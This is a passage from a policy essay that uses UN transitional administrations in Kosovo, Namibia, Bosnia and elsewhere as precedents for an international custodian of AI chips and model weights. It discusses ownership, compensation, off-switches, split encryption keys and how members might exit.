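Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's team moved in, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He says an accountant with ties that close would have to give up the audit.

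Gyges is right about authority. The UN mission in Cambodia at least had a legal right to see the ministries' files, whereas a company can end an evaluator's access or decline to renew it. His case on independence is weaker, because METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic had captured would probably not have published that.

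A custodian would draw on the same small pool of experts as the labs. It could ban its staff from holding shares in AI companies and make them wait before joining one, but their friendships with lab employees would be harder to regulate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes "cool off periods" among its protocols. A long waiting period would discourage good applicants, because the labs are the main employers of people with these skills.

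The founders could more easily change who controls redaction. A custodian would need secrecy too, since a full public account of a dangerous model might help somebody copy it. But the treaty could give inspectors a right of access that no company could withdraw, and require that their unredacted reports go to all member governments. The company could then ask to withhold information from the public without controlling what its supervisors learned.

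### The host state

The government of the country hosting the data centres could pressure a custodian without seizing anything, because it would issue the visas and building permits, and its grid would probably supply the electricity.

Thailand had this kind of hold over the UN in Cambodia, although it was only a neighbour. Its military profited from the cross-border logging and gem mining that also financed the Khmer Rouge. According to the SIPRI study, Thailand refused to allow UN checkpoints on its soil and required three days' notice before UN supply flights entered its airspace. The mission complained several times but could not press hard, because it needed Thai goodwill to bring the Khmer Rouge back into the peace process.

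The United States would have far more leverage over a custodian that kept half its computing power on American soil. It could delay a foreign inspector's visa or classify a test result on national security grounds. Each measure might be lawful and even sensible, and the other members would find it hard to prove that its purpose was to control the project.

### Data centres, off-switches and split weights

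MacAskill's plan to spread the data centres across the founding countries would keep any one government from holding them all, but the half in the United States might still be enough to make it independent of the others. If the project had three times the computing power that the largest American developer would otherwise have had, that half alone would have one and a half times as much as the developer. Spreading the sites would also give every other host government some leverage, and the same contractor might operate all of them.

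Off-switches protect against an open seizure, such as American troops entering a data centre. They are less useful against capture, because the leaders who hold the switches need a reason to use them and would get much of their information from the contractor. Shutting down the whole project over a late report or a missing test result would be so disproportionate that the contractor would not expect it to happen. The members would need smaller penalties that they would be willing to use, such as withholding a payment or giving some of the contractor's chips to a competitor. They would also need their own engineers to test the switches, or they would have to take the contractor's word that the switches worked.

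Splitting the encrypted weights among the founders would stop any one government from opening a stored model. But training changes the weights continually, so the contractor needs them in usable form for weeks or months. The founders would probably also rely on the contractor to tell them whether a finished model was safe to unlock. And the contractor's engineers would still know how they had built the model, and encryption can't divide that knowledge among governments.

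## Holding disputed property: mines, factories and power plants

Territorial administrations also held mines, factories and power stations that several parties claimed. This part of their work is the closest to holding chips or model weights. Holding such property involves three rights. Title is legal ownership, which normally includes the right to sell. Possession is physical control. The right to use is permission to operate a thing and, usually, to keep what it earns. For example, a company that rents servers has the right to use them, the data centre's operator possesses them, and a bank that financed them may have title. Custody combines possession with control over use, and leaves open who has title.

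### Namibia's uranium: title without possession

After the General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over Namibia, the UN Council for Namibia had legal authority over the territory but no officials running it. On 27 September 1974 the Council issued Decree No. 1, which banned anyone from mining, processing or exporting Namibia's natural resources without its permission. The Council could seize whatever people took without permission and hold it in trust for the Namibian people. It claimed an owner's power to decide who could take the minerals, but not ownership of them. It claimed this power on behalf of Namibians, who could not yet decide for themselves.

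South Africa ignored the decree, and companies operating in Namibia needed its permission rather than the Council's. The Rössing uranium mine, run by a subsidiary of the British-based Rio Tinto-Zinc, opened two years after the decree. The Council's supporters therefore turned to the countries that received the uranium. Twenty-one women occupied a British enrichment plant that reportedly processed Namibian uranium in March 1984, and the Council later praised them (*Council for Namibia commends supporters of resources decree*). In May 1985 the Council announced that it would sue Urenco, a European enrichment company, in the Netherlands (*Council for Namibia plans legal action to enforce Decree on resources*).

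A lawsuit could succeed only if a national court accepted the Council's authority. *The United Nations council for Namibia with special emphasis on its Decree*, a legal thesis, concludes that the Council's powers were legitimate, but Britain and some other governments did not accept that the General Assembly could grant them. The uranium's origin was also hard to prove, because enrichment plants process uranium that belongs to their customers, and batches from different mines get mixed. No court had enforced the decree by the time Namibia became independent in March 1990. A United Nations paper had proposed a register of the companies' profits so that an independent Namibia could claim damages, but the new government let Rössing keep mining.

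An AI body would be in a similar position if a treaty made it the owner of models that stayed on a company's servers. It could ask foreign courts to stop customers from using the models, but an answer sent over the internet is even harder to trace than a drum of uranium. Its ownership would be easier to enforce if the main customer countries had already agreed to uphold it in their own courts, an agreement the Council never secured.

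### The Kosovo Trust Agency: possession without settled title

Most of Kosovo's factories were "socially owned", which under the Yugoslav system meant they belonged to society as a whole rather than to the state or private owners. Workers' councils ran them and could keep the income but not sell the assets. Yugoslav lawyers never agreed on who the owner was, or even on whether social ownership was a form of ownership, according to Muharremi (2013), in *The Role of the United Nations and the European Union*.

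In the 1990s Serbia put most of these firms under emergency management, dismissed large numbers of Albanian workers, and sold some firms or merged them with Serbian ones. Whether those deals were valid depended on which laws the UN applied. The mission began with the law in force on 24 March 1999, but Kosovo's judges refused to apply it because they considered it discriminatory. The mission then switched to the law in force on 22 March 1989, just before Serbia ended Kosovo's autonomy, which made a decade of sales legally doubtful. IWPR, a journalism organisation, reported that Serbia considered Kosovo's state assets Serbian property, while Kosovo's government replied that Slobodan Milošević's regime had seized many of them arbitrarily.

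At first, the UN mission did not even have full possession of the firms. After the war, self-appointed directors took over many of them and leased out the assets for their own profit. The European Stability Initiative's *The Ottoman Dilemma* found that the mission's legal authority over property gave it little real influence, because it relied on the tolerance of local power brokers. The UN then offered private companies contracts to run the firms without owning them, but signed only 12 contracts for the roughly 330 firms it knew about.

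European Union officials, who ran the economic side of the mission, wanted to sell the firms. UN lawyers objected that an interim administrator could look after property but not dispose of it permanently, and they feared lawsuits from owners and creditors. In June 2002 the two sides settled on a Kosovo Trust Agency, formally separate from the mission. The mission's head still appointed its four international and four local directors, and could overrule them. Sales worked as follows:

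1. The agency created a new company and moved a socially owned firm's assets into it.
2. It sold the new company's shares to a bidder.
3. It held the money in trust for anyone who could prove that they had owned the old firm or that it owed them money.
4. A special court with a majority of international judges heard those claims.

Buyers received the land on a 99-year lease, which they could sell or mortgage. This let them use the land while the UN left the question of who owned it to whichever government eventually ruled Kosovo.

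Sales began in July 2003, but the agency suspended the third round on 7 October, according to IWPR's *Kosovo's Privatisation Hiccups* (2005). Before each sale, the agency had to decide whether the firm was still socially owned or had already been lawfully privatised. Its directors feared that they would be sued personally over a wrong decision in foreign courts, where their immunity in Kosovo would not protect them. The UN refused to extend that immunity because the EU paid these staff and they were not UN employees. The European Commission also refused, because they worked under the UN's authority. A UN official interviewed for *The politics of law in a post-conflict UN protectorate* (Grasten and Uberti, 2017) said that nobody was sure which organisation was responsible.

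In March 2004 Harri Holkeri, then head of the mission, concluded that the board was not doing its job. He told it to complete 11 sales and launch a third round, according to UNMIK's *SRSG Harri Holkeri's Decisions on KTA Matters* (2004). The legal problem remained until 2005, when the mission let the agency sell firms before examining rival claims instead of after. The agency could presume that any firm registered as socially owned at the end of 1988 still was. An owner who proved a claim would receive money from the sale instead of the firm.

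This protected the directors at the owners' expense. If the agency sold a firm for less than it was worth, the owner bore the loss. The UN had admitted before the first sales that it had no valuations (Armbruster 2003, *UN Plans Kosovo Asset Sell-Off*). The special court held in two cases that limiting owners to a share of the proceeds violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Muharremi concludes that the UN and the EU gave too much priority to shielding themselves from liability.

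By mid-2008 the agency had put 313 firms up for sale as 551 new companies and raised more than €383 million, about 11.5 per cent of Kosovo's annual output. In *Privatization and Post-Privatization in Kosova*, Mustafa, Rizvanolli and colleagues (2008) surveyed about 100 of the companies. They found sales, exports and employment growing faster than in the rest of the private sector, but nearly a third of privatised companies were inactive. Their institute had campaigned for privatisation for years, which is a reason for some caution about the favourable findings. The proceeds were frozen in the trust fund, and former workers were still waiting for the 20 per cent the mission had promised them. Mustafa and colleagues proposed setting aside 10 to 15 per cent for possible claims and investing the rest in Kosovo.

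### Trepča: stopping a use is easier than starting one

Trepča is a complex of about 40 mines and plants that produced lead, zinc and silver. Serbs and Albanians had long disputed control of it. Its lead smelter at Zvečan, in the Serb-majority north, restarted in June 2000 without pollution controls. UN officials measured emissions at 200 times the World Health Organization's norms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN tries to calm protest*. On 14 August UN police and NATO-led troops took over the smelter and shut it down.

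Serb protesters threw stones. Milan Ivanović, a local Serb leader, called the lead scare a ruse to justify the takeover, CBS News reported, although Serb and Albanian leaders had both taken blood tests in public. The mission removed the managers but promised to keep paying about 1,800 Serb workers (Deseret News' *Serbs hurl stones, sticks at NATO troops*).

The UN could stop the pollution within a morning without deciding who owned the smelter, but reviving Trepča was much harder. Several of the eight underground mines had flooded, and the mission's consortium of foreign companies planned to employ up to 2,000 people on repairs and other work, according to UNMIK. The smelter stayed shut, partly because few investors will rebuild a plant that someone else may own. In 2016, Kosovo's parliament passed a law giving the state 80 per cent of Trepča and the workers 20 per cent. Serbia rejected the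 law.

After closing the smelter, the mission was still responsible for the danger it had found. The Human Rights Advisory Panel later established that the UN had left Roma families living beside the smelter and its waste for years. An AI custodian could similarly switch off a dangerous model before its ownership was settled. But it would then have to guard the model and might have to pay the engineers to stay, because they would know best what was wrong with it.

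### The electricity company: theft by a custodian's own official

Jo Trutschler, the international head of Kosovo's electricity company, KEK, stole from it while it was under UN administration. During an energy crisis, the EU was paying for electricity imports from Bulgaria, and some of that power went on to Serbia. Trutschler had Serbia's utility pay $4.3 million that it owed KEK into an account he controlled in Gibraltar. When others discovered the fraud, he moved some of the money to Belize. He had also obtained €220,000 through false invoices and used a fake academic title to get the job, according to the Antigua Observer's summary of the UN auditors' report, *Investigation into the fraudulent diversion of $4.3 million* (2003).

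The mission referred the case to the EU's anti-fraud office in April 2002, and a German court convicted him in June 2003 (Agence Europe 2003) and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. Investigators recovered most of the €3.9 million. European Sources Online puts the amount recovered at about €3 million, and IWPR's *Kosovo* puts it at about €3.5 million. His may not have been an isolated case. Derk van der Wijk, the Trust Agency's former head of internal audit, told the news agency IPS that procurement fraud at KEK "occurred frequently".

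Trutschler could redirect the income from the electricity without removing any turbines. Similarly, an official who allocated a custodian's computing time could sell some of it privately without moving any chips. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss this, so auditors would also need to compare the chips' workloads and electricity use with what the members had approved.

### Who would own the weights

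Suppose a company trains a model for nine governments in an American data centre. Forethought's draft treaty would make the joint organisation the owner, which would leave several disputes open:

- The company might start from a model it already had. The new weights would then embody years of its earlier work, and the contract would have to establish whether the organisation had bought that work or only licensed it.
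- Members could contribute services or products instead of money. A government that supplied chips might later argue that it had only lent them.
- The host state's courts would normally apply their own law to chips on its soil, even if the treaty gave them to the organisation. The host would have to write the treaty's ownership rules into its own law.

Title to weights is also less certain than title to chips. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects numbers that a training program produced, so companies rely largely on secrecy and contracts. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay. American companies could use that ruling to demand payment for their weights.

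The founders of an AI custodian could avoid some of Kosovo's trouble by choosing the governing law, a cut-off date for earlier claims and a tribunal before anything changed hands. They would also need rules on liability, which Forethought's draft treaty lacks. A sensible starting point would be to make each party liable for what it controlled. The organisation would be liable for a wrongful taking or a bad decision about use, the contractor for carelessly losing the weights, and the host state for interfering with the site. Individual officials would need protection from personal lawsuits over honest mistakes, or they might stop signing decisions, as the Trust Agency's directors did. Claimants would then need an organisation they could sue, with money to pay them.

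### What the founders would owe, and when

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, usually the market value on the day of the taking. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, in a case about raisins, that this covers movable goods as well as land. A rule that limits how owners use their property usually requires no payment. Custody would therefore cost governments more than licensing or inspection.

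Chips have a market price, but model weights are harder to value because companies rarely sell those of their best models. A company might have spent $1 billion training a model and expect $5 billion in profit from it. If a treaty had already banned private use of the model, a government could call it worthless, and the company would reply that the government had destroyed the value before taking it. There is also a case for paying nothing for a dangerous model. In 1928 the US Supreme Court let Virginia order the cutting of cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value. That reasoning might allow a custodian to delete a dangerous model without compensation, but it would be much less persuasive if the custodian ran the model and kept the profits.

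Freezing disputed AI models and chips until a court decides would destroy most of their value. In Kosovo, four years passed between the UN's arrival and the first sales. Machinery rusted, but the land and the ore were still there. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, if chip prices stayed constant, somebody could match the $1 billion model after four years for about $12 million. If $10 billion worth of chips lose their value evenly over five years, they are worth only $2 billion after four.

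The Trust Agency's 2005 rule offers a partial answer, because it let people use the assets while the ownership claims continued. An AI body could do the same, but it should not limit compensation to what the assets later earned, since a model kept in secure storage and never used earns nothing. An independent valuer could assess what the assets were worth on the day they were taken, and the members could pay that amount into a fund before the tribunal decided who should receive it.

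The founders could lease chips instead of taking title to them. Under a three-year lease, the body would possess and use the chips, while the companies would still own them and receive rent. On the same assumption about depreciation, the chips would lose 60 per cent of their value during the lease, and the rent would have to cover that loss. When the lease ended, the companies would get back old but usable hardware.

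A lease would solve less for model weights than for a mine, because weights can be copied. Returning a mine settles who has it. A tribunal that returned a model could order everyone else to delete their copies and let inspectors search their servers, but no search could prove that every copy was gone.

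## Exit: how the body gives up its powers

An international body exits when it hands over its powers and its mandate ends. Final status, meaning who will own or govern what the body controlled, is a separate question. The League settled the Saar's final status before it left, by letting the inhabitants vote. Kosovo's final status is still in dispute, and the UN mission there is still open.

### Four triggers

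The simplest trigger is a fixed date. It reassures whoever is due to take over, and it forces the staff to plan. But opponents can wait for it. Suppose obstruction costs a local party 2 units of aid a month, and the party expects to gain 24 by undoing the body's work after it leaves. Holding out for two years would cost 48, which is more than the party would gain, but obstruction becomes worthwhile once less than twelve months remain. Eastern Slavonia's two-year limit largely escaped this problem because both sides had agreed at the start that Croatia would take over.

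Founders can instead tie exit to conditions, so that the body leaves when its work is done. But anyone who benefits from the body's presence, or dislikes one of the conditions, can keep a condition from being met. Long lists are especially hard to complete. If each of seven conditions independently had a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be only 48 per cent.

A vote lets people decide with information that the founders lacked. But somebody may be able to block it, as Russia can block a decision to end the Kosovo mission.

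The last trigger is collapse, when war, a host's refusal or an empty budget ends the body's control before anybody has decided to end it. Danzig's status ended this way in 1939. Founders can decide in advance who should take charge of the body's assets after a collapse, since otherwise the assets go to whoever is closest.

### West New Guinea: the promise that came after the handover

The August 1962 agreement between the Netherlands and Indonesia let the UN transfer West New Guinea to Indonesia at any time from 1 May 1963, and the UN did so that day. Indonesia had no reason to obstruct a mission that was about to give it the territory.

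Indonesia promised to let the inhabitants choose, before the end of 1969, whether to remain part of Indonesia. The agreement made all adults eligible to take part, in accordance with international practice. UN experts were meant to stay after the handover to help prepare the vote, but they never took up the work, and Indonesia left the UN for much of 1965 and 1966.

In 1968 a UN representative, the Bolivian diplomat Fernando Ortiz-Sanz, arrived with a small staff. He suggested that people in the towns vote individually. Indonesia refused and organised assemblies of selected delegates instead. The 1,022 delegates voted in this "Act of Free Choice" in July and August 1969 on behalf of about 800,000 people, and all of them chose Indonesia. Ortiz-Sanz recorded reservations about the lack of political freedom. The General Assembly took note of the result that November.

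The UN left on time because it postponed the most contentious obligation, a vote in the territory, until after it had given up control there. In early 1963 it could have refused to hand over the territory until the vote took place, though Indonesia might then have gone back to war. By the time of the vote in 1969, the UN no longer had anything it could withhold to enforce the obligation.

### Kosovo: "standards before status"

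In April 2002 Michael Steiner, then head of the UN mission in Kosovo, told the Security Council that Kosovo would have to meet certain standards before anybody discussed its final status. In December 2003 the mission published standards in eight fields, including democratic institutions, freedom of movement, the return of refugees and property rights. Western governments offered a review in mid-2005.

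Albanian leaders had only a weak incentive to treat minorities better, because success would earn them talks rather than independence. Serbia had an incentive to want Kosovo to miss the standards, because meeting them might move it closer to independence. Some of the standards also depended on Kosovo's Serbs taking part in institutions that Belgrade discouraged them from joining.

On 17 March 2004, riots broke out in Kosovo after the media reported that Serbs had chased Albanian children into a river, where three drowned. Investigators never confirmed the chase. About 50,000 people took part in the riots over two days. Nineteen people died, and about 4,000, most of them Serbs, fled their homes. Rioters damaged or destroyed hundreds of houses and about thirty Orthodox churches and monasteries.

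The riots brought the talks on status forward, although by the mission's own logic they should have caused a delay. Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat whom the UN Secretary-General had asked to review the policy, concluded in 2004 that it lacked credibility and recommended a shorter list of priorities. In October 2005 he reported uneven progress on the standards but said talks should begin anyway, and they did.

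Eide may well have been right that further delay was dangerous. But the UN had dropped its condition under pressure from people who had not met it, and a party to any later agreement could conclude that it too could escape a condition by applying pressure. The founders of the policy would have done better to ask for less and to say exactly what meeting the standards would earn.

### East Timor: leaving and coming back

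East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002. The UN gave up its power to govern that day but left a successor mission of about 5,000 troops, with police and civilian advisers. It reduced that mission in stages, and by May 2005 only a small political mission remained.

In March 2006 Timor-Leste's government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, about 40 per cent of the army, who had deserted their barracks in protest at what they called discrimination against men from the west of the country. By late May soldiers, police and armed civilians were fighting in the capital, and soldiers shot dead several unarmed police officers who were leaving their headquarters under UN escort. Dozens of people died, and about 150,000 fled their homes in a country of roughly a million. Australian-led troops arrived at the government's request. Mari Alkatiri, the prime minister, resigned in June, and in August the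 Security Council created a new mission, with up to 1,608 police, that stayed until the end of 2012.

The UN had hurriedly recruited the police, many from the old Indonesian force, and built the army around former guerrillas, and the two forces distrusted each other. People often cite the crisis as proof that the UN left too soon, but some of the leaders' quarrels dated from the 1970s, and a longer UN government would have had to overrule politicians who had just won an election. The UN might have helped by keeping more police and advisers there after independence, without keeping the power to govern.

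The mistake could also be repaired, though people who lost relatives or homes suffered greatly. The UN came back as the guest of a sovereign government and did not take back the power to make laws. A custodian that released a dangerous model too soon could not undo the release, because others would have copies.

### Bosnia: conditions nobody meets

The Peace Implementation Council first tried dates for closing the High Representative's office in Bosnia. In 2006 it planned to close the office in mid-2007, and then it postponed the closure by a year. In February 2008 its Steering Board replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions, which Bosnians call "5+2". OHR, the Office of the High Representative, lists them as follows:

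- a lasting division of state property between the state and lower levels of government
- a lasting settlement of defence property
- completion of the arbitration award for the Brčko district
- fiscal sustainability
- entrenchment of the rule of law
- signature of a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the European Union
- a "positive assessment" of the situation by the Steering Board, based on full compliance with the Dayton agreement

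Bosnia signed the EU agreement in June 2008, and by 2011 it had met every objective except the two on property, which are still unmet. The final condition sets no measurable standard, so the Steering Board could keep the office open even if Bosnia met all the others.

Conditions that have been met can also lapse. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), which covers the six months to mid-April, describes the state institutions' finances as fragile and finds no progress on two laws about the courts. It considers a comprehensive solution on state property "highly unlikely" in the short to medium term, because the authorities of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority half of the country, reject the Constitutional Court's decisions on the subject.

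Republika Srpska's leaders are among those who most want the office closed, yet they refuse the main condition for closing it, which is to accept a property law on the court's terms. In October 2026 their government told the Security Council that the whole 5+2 agenda has no legal basis, according to РТРС's *Влада Српске*. Politicians who want the office to stay have a reason not to compromise, since a deal would bring closure nearer. But they would also gain something from a deal, because the dispute blocks investment projects, mostly in the Bosniak-Croat half of the country.

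The High Representative could meet the condition by imposing a property law himself. But the law would depend on a power that was about to end, and Republika Srpska might ignore it once he had gone.

The office also lost its High Representative in 2026, when Christian Schmidt resigned under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). The Steering Board met for two days in early June without agreeing on a successor, Xinhua reported in *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). The United States, Italy and Turkey favoured an Italian diplomat, Antonio Zanardi Landi, while Washington opposed the other contender, René Troccaz, the French envoy to the Balkans. Filipović adds in *Bašić za 'DDBiH': Uslovi '5+2' nisu još uvijek ispunjeni* that choosing Troccaz might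 have led the Americans to pull out of the office, which the EU would have struggled to fund alone.

The board then made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from 1 July and set itself a target of 14 July for a permanent appointment (OHR, *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council*). It missed the target, and there was still no successor on 1 December, according to Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026). Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026) reports that Russia disputes whether an acting High Representative has any legal standing.

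Hardly any outside power says it wants Bosnia's Office of the High Representative to continue indefinitely. Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* reported in July that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in Sarajevo that the EU wants it closed, as the United States does. Russia and China want Bosnia's politicians to take over at once. In the Security Council on 30 October, the American representative, Tammy Bruce, said a High Representative succeeds by fostering a stable Bosnia, even if that makes his own job unnecessary, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Američka predstavnica u UN-u* (2026). The office's report to that meeting recorded no progress on 5+2, the objectives and conditions set for its closure.

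The disagreement is about the terms for closing the office. Western governments fear that an unconditional closure would reward the politicians who blocked the conditions and help Republika Srpska secede. Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, has proposed a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). Opponents would have less to block, but they could wait out the deadline. On 2 December, after another two-day board meeting, Crishock again urged Bosnia's parliament to pass a property law, Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026) reported.

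### What Caplan and Zaum conclude

Richard Caplan edited the fullest comparison of such exits, *Exit Strategies and State Building* (2012). He treats exit as a gradual transition, in which a mission hands over its tasks at different times and often leaves a smaller successor behind. He sees uses for deadlines, elections and benchmarks but doesn't think any of them works as a formula, because each can lead a mission to leave on schedule while the peace is still weak.

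Dominik Zaum's *The Norms and Politics of Exit* (2009) argues that the timing of a mission's exit depends on politics and ideas about legitimate rule as well as on progress in the territory. Governments accept foreign administration only as a temporary departure from self-government, so pressure to end it grows whether or not local institutions are ready.

Kosovo and East Timor fit Zaum's account well. Bosnia fits less well, because the High Representative's office has outlasted local pressure for self-government by decades. One reason may be that Bosnia already has its own elected government and a seat at the UN, so foreign supervision looks less like a denial of independence. An AI custodian would face even less of this pressure, because no population would be waiting to govern itself. Its founders would have to use the treaty to create the kind of pressure to leave that the East Timorese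 put on their administrators.

Caplan's idea of a gradual transition suits chips better than weights. A custodian could return a tenth of its chips, watch how the owner used them, and stop if something went wrong. It could also let members use a model remotely before giving anyone a copy, but it would have to release the weights themselves all at once.

### Three endings for a custodian

The custodian could release its models to the member states. This most resembles the handover of a territory, and it would satisfy members who had paid for the models. But as in West New Guinea, any conditions on later use would depend on promises from governments that already had what they wanted. The custodian would keep some hold over members that needed its chips to run the models, but only until they had chips of their own.

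The body could also keep the models and its monopoly on development permanently. Guarding the models permanently makes sense if they stay dangerous however old they get. The monopoly is much harder to defend, because whoever controlled the body would control the most capable AI indefinitely. William MacAskill's note for Forethought lists aims for an international project, including that no single country ends up controlling superintelligence and that the project avoids locking in major decisions where possible.

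Destroying every copy of the model would remove the need for a guard, but it would also give up whatever good the model could have done. The custodian's members might also keep finding reasons to wait. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended that the two laboratories holding the last known smallpox virus destroy it on 30 June 1999. In 1999 the assembly postponed this for further research, in 2002 it extended the delay, and the stocks still exist. The research may have been worth the delay, but a custodian could make the same argument every year if its model was useful for studying dangerous models.

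The three endings differ in how reversible they are. Members who kept a model locked up could still release or delete it later. Release cannot be undone, and deletion can be undone only if somebody has kept a copy or can train the model again. Members who are uncertain therefore have a reason to choose storage, but its reversibility also explains how a temporary custodian could become permanent without anybody deciding that it should.

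### Forethought's interim clause

Forethought's interim treaty would have to be replaced with definitive terms within five years after AGI, or by 2045 at the latest, so the deadline combines a condition with a fixed date.

A government that liked the interim terms could dispute that the condition had been met by pointing to some useful task that people still did more cheaply than AI. The draft provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when developers have reached AGI, but does not specify who would appoint it.

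The fixed date limits what a government could gain by stalling. If AGI arrived in 2030, the definitive terms would be due by 2035. A government that stopped the committee from recognising AGI's arrival could delay the terms by ten years, to 2045. If AGI arrived in 2040 or later, the committee's decision would make no difference, because the 2045 date would apply anyway.

A more serious problem is that the permanent treaty might come too late to shape the project. MacAskill thinks superintelligence may follow AGI very soon, and his project would eventually build it. The interim organisation might therefore build superintelligence and decide whom it serves within the five years, before the members negotiate the permanent rules. The treaty might also come too late to protect the project's monopoly. If computing needs kept falling threefold a year, an outsider could match the first AGI after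 five years with 1/243 of the original computation.

MacAskill took the two-stage design from Intelsat, where it worked, though slowly. The 1964 agreements set a target of January 1970 for definitive terms and kept the interim terms in force until the definitive ones replaced them. That happened in February 1973, three years late, and the new terms cut the American share of the votes. By then, other countries had their own satellite programmes and ground stations. If AGI widened the American lead, the United States would have less reason to make a similar concession.

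To discourage members from missing the deadline, the founders could add a penalty that the strongest member would dislike. For example, its share of the votes could fall to 40 per cent at the deadline and stay there until the members agreed on something else. This would give the United States a reason to negotiate on time, but also another reason not to join.

### The MIRI draft: a halt without a date

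Scher and colleagues propose a halt on AI development that would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades, rather than until a fixed date. They cite a 2025 public statement that calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

Like the Steering Board's "positive assessment" of Bosnia, this condition has no agreed measurement. Critics could also say that the halt would prevent researchers from meeting it, because they couldn't test safety methods on more capable models if nobody may train them. The draft's restrictions target research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, so a good deal of safety research could continue on existing models and might produce a convincing theory of how to control stronger systems. But a government that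 wanted to prolong the halt could always ask for evidence from a system that the agreement forbids.

A fixed end date would be worse for the agreement's purpose. The halt would end whether or not anyone had solved the safety problem, and developers could save money and prepare designs for that day. A better compromise would be a compulsory review every few years, with published tests. The United States and China could still keep the halt in place, but they would have to give written reasons for continuing it.

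Withdrawal would give a state little freedom under this plan, and a small country would in effect still be bound by the ban, because the coalition would try to stop dangerous development everywhere. Scher and colleagues want states outside the coalition to face export controls and sanctions, and they want the coalition to disrupt any project to build superintelligence if necessary.

The United States or China could leave both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If one of the two countries left the agreement, the other might therefore have only months to react, though both would have to rebuild their training projects first. A short notice period can offer little protection, as North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty shows. The treaty lets a state leave on three months'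 notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and declared in January 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day. It kept its reactor and its plutonium, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

### If a member walked out

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice. If the United States announced that it was leaving, lawyers could argue for years about whether it had the right to.

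If the United States left, the organisation would still own the chips on American soil, half of its total, but American police would control the roads to the data centres. The other founders could use the off-switches to stop the chips, but that would not get them back, and American engineers would have time to look for a way around the switches. If the treaty promised departing members their money back, the United States' 52 per cent stake in a $1 trillion project would entitle it to $520 billion, valued at cost, while the other eight founders would have put in only $150 billion between them. Their cheapest way to pay would be to let the United States keep the chips, which the off-switches were meant to prevent.

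Britain's departure from Euratom, the European nuclear community, is the nearest precedent for this kind of separation. Euratom formally owned the civil plutonium and enriched uranium in its member states, though the holders could use it. The withdrawal agreement ended Euratom's ownership of the material in Britain and transferred its inspection equipment there to Britain, which paid for it. The exit went smoothly, but Britain had possessed nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and nobody feared what it would do with the material.

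The encrypted weights would be easier to protect. Unlocking the model takes six of the key's nine shares, and the United States would leave with one. Any six of the eight remaining founders could still unlock the model. The project could survive three departures, but after a fourth the remaining founders would hold only five shares and could never unlock the model without a former member's help.

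The eight remaining founders could also cancel the American share. Each share is a point on a curve that crosses the vertical axis at the key. The eight could jointly generate a second random curve that crosses the axis at zero, and add its height to each of their own points. Their new points would lie on a different curve with the same key, and the old American point would not fit it. They would then delete their old points. Once four of them had done so, at most five old points would remain, including the American one, too few to rebuild the key.

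None of this would protect a model that was running, and so decrypted, in an American data centre when the United States left. The treaty could require the project to stop running and training models on a member's soil as soon as that member gave notice. But a government planning to leave would have strong reason to seize the model before giving notice.

The project could not recover what its staff knew. Engineers who had spent three years there would remember which methods had worked, and many of them would be Americans going home to American companies. Contracts could forbid them to use the secrets, but breaches would be hard to police, and California won't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. If the Netherlands left, the project would lose fewer people and chips, but the supply of ASML's machines could be at risk.

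### Hard to leave, or hard to get rid of

A safety body that members could leave easily would be weak even if nobody left. Any large member could threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote. If one did leave, others might follow, because no member would want to hold back while others built. This is the main argument for long notice periods and for making a member give up dangerous models and chips before it leaves.

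The opposing fear is that the body could become a government nobody can remove. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think it would carry less of that risk than the present course. A member that believed the custodian was serving one country's interests would need a way to leave. Strict exit terms would also deter states from joining, especially those that stand to lose the most AI chips.

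The two concerns conflict less if the treaty separates leaving the organisation from taking its assets. After giving a year's notice, a member could stop paying, voting and obeying new rules, but the models would stay where they were and inspectors would keep their access to large groups of chips. Small members would probably accept this. The United States and China might also sign it, but the treaty could not force them to honour it.

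Expiry could work similarly. If the mandate ran out without agreement on a successor, the custodian could keep guarding its models but lose the authority to run them, train new ones or stop anybody else from building. Members who wanted the models back in use would have to agree on new terms, and nobody could prolong the monopoly simply by blocking a vote. Guarding the models would still require funding, and members who disliked the custodian could withhold it. A sudden stop would also harm hospitals or power grids that depended on the models, and governments fearing this might extend the old mandate year after year.

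## Which design features went with success

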